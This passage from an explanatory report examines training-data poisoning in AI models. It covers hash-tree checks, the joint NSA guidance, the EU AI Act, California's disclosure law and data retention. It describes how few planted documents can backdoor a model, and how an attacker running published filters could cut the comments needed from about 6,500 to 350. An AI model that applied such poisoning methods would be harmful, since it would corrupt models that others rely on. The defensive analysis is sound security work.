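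The publishing process did not check whether Red Hat used the branch for releases. BoostSecurity inferred from what npm let through that it accepted the packages because they came from the right project and a release file with the right name. A rule that accepted releases only from a protected branch would have stopped these packages, as would an optional npm feature that holds each release until a maintainer approves it.

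Checking the branch would not have stopped a similar attack three weeks earlier. On 11 May, attackers published 84 infected packages from TanStack, a popular set of programming tools, with valid records that named the correct project and branch. SLSA (2026), the group behind the standard for these records, explains that the attackers ran their own code inside TanStack's normal build process. It says stricter separation between builds would have prevented this. Rebuilding the packages from the same source on a clean system would also have exposed the tampering, because the resulting files would have been different.

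The same kind of check could work for a training corpus. An outsider could run the developer's published filters on the same Common Crawl releases and compare hash trees, provided the filters always give the same output for the same input. If an insider had added 250 documents after the last filter, the trees would differ. But if those documents had come from the web and passed the filters, the outsider's copy would contain them too, and the trees would match.

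## Rules and duties for those who hold the data

Matching hash trees can prove that two organisations hold the same corpus, but someone still has to be responsible for its contents. The false comment on the motoring site passes through at least five parties before it influences anyone's choice of car.

| Holder | What they can check | What they usually can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Site owner | Who posts comments, and how many at once | Whether a model will learn from the page |
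| Crawler operator | What the server sent, and when | Who wrote each part of the page |
| Curator | Patterns across millions of pages | Whether a comment is sincere |
| Developer | How the finished model behaves | Who wrote the text, once extraction has merged it |
| Deployer (a company that uses the model) | What the system does in its own business | What is in nearly all the training data |

The site owner has the best chance of stopping the comment but little reason to protect a stranger's model. The deployer, whose customers get the bad advice, usually knows the least about the training data. The three parties in between can each truthfully say they passed on what they received, so the comment can reach a user even if no one broke a promise.

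### The joint guidance of May 2025

The most detailed official advice is *AI Data Security*, which the NSA wrote with the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the national cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers three areas of risk: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift. The second area is wider than its name, since it includes accidental duplicates, missing metadata and statistical bias. The agencies recommend ten general practices:

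| Practice | Main effect on tampering |
|---|---|
| Use reliable sources and record where data came from | Keeps out some false text and helps trace the rest |
| Check hashes in storage and transit | Reveals later changes |
| Sign the data and every revision | Shows whose key approved a change |
| Use trusted computing infrastructure | Makes changes during processing harder |
| Classify data and control access | Limits who can change it |
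| Encrypt data | Stops people without the key from reading it |
| Use certified storage devices | Protects the encryption from attack |
| Use privacy-preserving techniques, such as masking names | Little, but a thief learns less |
| Erase drives before reusing or discarding them | Little, but nobody can recover the old data |
| Repeat risk assessments | Can expose gaps in the other nine |

Only the first practice deals directly with text that was false when it arrived. Most of the others would work well to protect data the developer already holds. For example, the agencies advise developers to check the training database's certificate before every training run, and to abort the run and audit the database if the check fails. That should catch an employee who adds 250 documents to a signed corpus without the signing key.

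The agencies ask suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material. They want a stronger promise from dataset curators, who should be able to certify, to the best of their ability, that a dataset contained no malicious or inaccurate material when they published it. The qualifier "to the best of their ability" is necessary because no curator could honestly guarantee this for ten billion documents.

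Another suggestion, which would give customers more information, is that curators and model developers should ideally describe their filtering methods and supply evidence, such as test results, that the methods work. Customers would need that evidence because, as the agencies admit, filtering at web scale is only a best effort.

They still hold each organisation responsible for keeping malicious and inaccurate material out of the data it uses. They advise any organisation that can't afford the necessary checks not to use web-crawled datasets until there is a way to establish trust in them. Taken literally, this advice would rule out web data for many universities and small companies, and even large developers can't check everything.

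None of this guidance is legally binding. In its announcement, which mainly addressed defence bodies and their contractors, the NSA (2025) wrote that organisations are "encouraged to adopt" the practices. A developer faces no penalty under the guidance for ignoring it, though a customer could require the practices by contract.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties. Articles 10 and 15 apply to *high-risk* systems, which include AI for certain listed uses, such as recruitment, and AI safety components in regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 53 applies to *general-purpose* models, the kind behind chatbots. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards were late.

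| Article | Subject | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Data governance | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The same dates |
| 53 | Documentation and a public summary of training data | 2 August 2025, but 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |

A high-risk system already on the market when its compliance date arrives is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A recruitment tool with a backdoor could therefore go on sale to private companies in November 2027 and never have to meet Article 15, as long as its maker does not change the design significantly.

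**Article 10** requires the makers of high-risk systems to manage the origin, labelling and cleaning of their data and to check it for harmful biases. Under the amended text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10*, datasets must be "to the best extent possible, free of errors". The quality criteria do not mention tampering. Good records of origin would help an investigator who already suspected a source. A bias check might happen to reveal a planted prejudice against a group of job applicants, but a few hundred poisoned examples in a large dataset would barely change the statistics used in the check. The maker may also have built the system on someone else's general-purpose model and never had access to the pre-training corpus.

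The European Commission's *Article 15* is the only one of the three that mentions data poisoning. It requires technical solutions to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data and pre-trained components. Makers of systems that keep learning after release must also reduce the risk of biased outputs feeding back into later inputs.

Compliance could prevent some tampering, particularly with stored data. But Article 15 doesn't require a specific detection rate, and no known filter reliably catches poison written as fluent text. A maker could restrict access, filter the data and scan the finished model, and still sell it with a backdoor. The more certain benefit is that the maker has to consider poisoning, and a regulator can ask what steps the maker took.

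A system also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets certain conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. According to the preamble to the amendments, this holds only as far as the product's declaration of conformity covers those requirements. How well this protects training data will depend largely on whether the declarations deal with that data or only with ordinary software flaws.

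To keep responsibility clear between companies, Article 25 requires the maker of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a model, tool, service or component for it to agree in writing on the information and access the maker needs. The list doesn't name datasets, and the article exempts suppliers who release their work to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless that work is a general-purpose model. An open dataset that thousands of developers use may therefore come with no such agreement.

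A company that turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, for example by adapting a chatbot to screen job applicants, takes over the original maker's legal duties. The original maker must then supply technical documentation, disclose known failures and allow testing, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the new company responsible for data it has no way to examine.

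### The public summary of training data

Of the three articles, only Article 53 already applies. It requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. They must also keep technical documentation for the EU's AI Office, which can request it but must protect trade secrets. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, most open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty, but their developers must still publish the summary.

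According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must use the summary to list large public datasets, describe private ones, and state whether they trained on users' data or synthetic data. For web pages they scraped, they must name their crawlers, give the collection period and list the top 10 percent of domains. Since 2 August 2026, a developer that publishes no summary has risked a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

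A summary like this could reveal a large propaganda site. Suppose a developer scraped as many hosts as Common Crawl did in August 2026, about 40 million, and ranked them by number of pages. The list would have four million entries. The average host in that release had 53 pages, so the Pravda network's English-language site, with about 40,000 archived pages, would almost certainly be on it. But 250 planted comments on 250 respectable sites would not show up, because the list includes sites but not their commenters.

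Smaller companies have to list only their top 5 percent of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A company that scraped a million domains could leave out 99.9 percent of them. The rule reduces small companies' work, but they have the fewest people to check their data, so outsiders would learn least about some of the most exposed models.

The summary is more useful after someone has found poisoned data elsewhere. If researchers discovered that a public dataset had been altered, they could look for models whose summaries named it. They may need to read several summaries for one model, because a company that fine-tunes an existing model only has to summarise the data it added and refer readers to the original model's summary.

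All this depends on developers publishing proper summaries. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched exhaustively and found only five published by 12 January 2026, none of them from a major developer. Fines became possible almost seven months later, so that count is a poor guide to compliance today. The researchers also point out that the Commission gave readers no way to judge whether a summary is good enough. They drew up 242 measures, partly to expose summaries that developers fill in vaguely or in bad faith.

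### California's disclosure law

California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a similar summary since 1 January 2026. The law covers systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, counts 12 required topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the dates of collection, any cleaning, and any use of synthetic data. The law exempts certain security, aviation and defence systems, but not small companies or open models. It sets no penalty, so the state would probably enforce it through its unfair competition law.

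The published summaries are broad. OpenAI's covers its systems together and groups the data into public material, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. OpenAI says collection began around 2018. Popular AI reports that xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, also names only broad groups. If researchers found that a particular public dataset was poisoned, they couldn't tell from such categories whether Grok or ChatGPT was trained on it. The law requires developers to say whether they cleaned their data, but not whether the cleaning worked.

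xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its argument that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI also argues that the law unconstitutionally compels it to speak, is too vague, and takes its property by forcing it to reveal trade secrets. California replies that it wants only factual, high-level descriptions, which help people compare products, and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

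In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026), the judge found that xAI had not yet shown it was likely to win. An appeals court heard an appeal of that refusal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November. The law remains in force.

More general summaries are easier for California to defend against the trade-secret claim, but they are less useful for tracing bad data. If California wins because the summaries are general, the ruling could confirm the duty to publish them but leave them too vague for security work.

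Outsiders also can't easily check whether a summary is accurate. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* describes a copyright case in which Meta listed only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, as training material. The judge said it seemed "rather fanciful" that Meta had used just nine. Meta made that disclosure to a court, where opponents could challenge it. A summary on a company's website gets less scrutiny, and a developer with poor records could unintentionally leave things out.

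### Keeping less data

A holder can also reduce the risk by holding less data. *Data minimisation* means collecting only what a task needs, and a *retention limit* sets a date for deleting the data. Suppose a chatbot company stores a million conversations a day. A thief who copies the whole store gets 30 million conversations if the company deletes them after 30 days, and 365 million if it keeps them for a year.

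Both measures also limit tampering. A false note in an assistant's memory can't influence a purchase in June if the software deleted the note in March. Cursor's attacker could not have used customers' credentials if Cursor had never stored them.

The NSA lists minimisation among the measures for collecting data and secure deletion among those for running a system. Deletion has to be thorough because a deleted file often remains on the drive until something overwrites it. One method, cryptographic erasure, encrypts the stored data and later destroys the key, which makes every copy encrypted with that key unreadable at once.

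The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) legally requires those who hold personal data to minimise it and limit how long they keep it. The European Commission has proposed changes to the regulation, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that these were split off from the AI Act amendments and are not yet law. The GDPR's limits don't apply to text that isn't about an identifiable person, such as most opinions about cars.

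Developers have strong reasons to keep data anyway. Old conversations may help train the next model, and keeping original text protects against model collapse. In their joint guidance, the agencies recommend both minimising data and adding more clean training data.

Investigators also need old records. Once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, companies will have to keep those systems' automatic logs for at least six months. Six months of logs would be enough to investigate an attack discovered within weeks, but not an exposure that lasted as long as the one from Microsoft's storage link.

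A rule in the 2026 amendments lets companies use sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias. They must record who has access, let no other party see the data, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. These requirements protect the people the data describes, but after deletion an outside auditor can't repeat the test on the same data, and a company that later suspects someone altered the data can't examine it.

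The agencies acknowledge a similar problem with their signed, append-only database, since a company may need to delete old material from it. A hash tree partly solves this. The company can delete a document but keep its 32-byte hash, and everyone can still check the remaining documents against the same root. For the ten billion documents in the Dolma 3 pool, the hashes would take about 320 gigabytes. For short personal details, such as phone numbers, the company should add a secret random value before hashing, because an attacker could otherwise try every possible number until one matched.

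Courts can override a company's retention limits. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge hearing copyright claims by *The New York Times* and other publishers ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. The order stopped covering new chats in late September, but OpenAI had to keep the more than four months' worth it had already saved. The publishers wanted the chats preserved as evidence of copying, but this meant that users who had deleted a chat to keep it private were relying on OpenAI's security for much longer than they had expected.

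### Whether to publish how a corpus was made

xAI's case against disclosure is about competitors. There is also a security argument, because a published pipeline tells attackers what they have to get past. LAION's lists of web addresses showed anyone which expired domains to buy, and Wikipedia's regular snapshot times made it possible to predict when a false edit would be copied.

Published filters could also help an attacker who plants comments. At the rates Graf and colleagues measured, an attacker who posts without checking the pages needs about 6,500 comments to get 250 into a corpus like Dolma 3. An attacker who ran the same filters first and skipped every page that failed would need only about 350, which moderators would be less likely to notice. The lower figure assumes that the next corpus uses the same filters and that the pages don't change much before the crawler arrives.

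However, Graf and colleagues could measure this weakness only because Ai2 had published its filters, and Ai2 and other developers can now fix it. Hong and colleagues found passports and résumés in CommonPool because anyone could download it. Outsiders can't audit a private corpus like this, so its flaws may last longer. In *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, the Knight First Amendment Institute supports California's law and makes a broader case for disclosure, arguing that the companies building these systems shouldn't decide what the public learns about them.

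Secrecy is also weaker protection than it appears. An attacker can practise on Ai2's filters and hope that a private developer uses similar ones, or post more comments. Employees and suppliers, who could do the most damage, may already know how the private pipeline works.

Much of the conflict is about timing. An attacker can't change a crawl that has already finished, so publishing its sources and filters helps them only if the developer builds the next corpus the same way. Wikipedia could announce that it copies articles in random order, keep each order secret until the snapshot is complete, and then publish it. Image hashes also make a list like LAION's safer to publish.

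Filters are harder to handle this way because developers reuse them. A developer could publish its general method and test results, and show the exact settings only to auditors who agree to keep them confidential. The AI Office can already demand private documentation under Article 53, so regulators could learn more than what is in the public summary, though they would still have to know what to look for.
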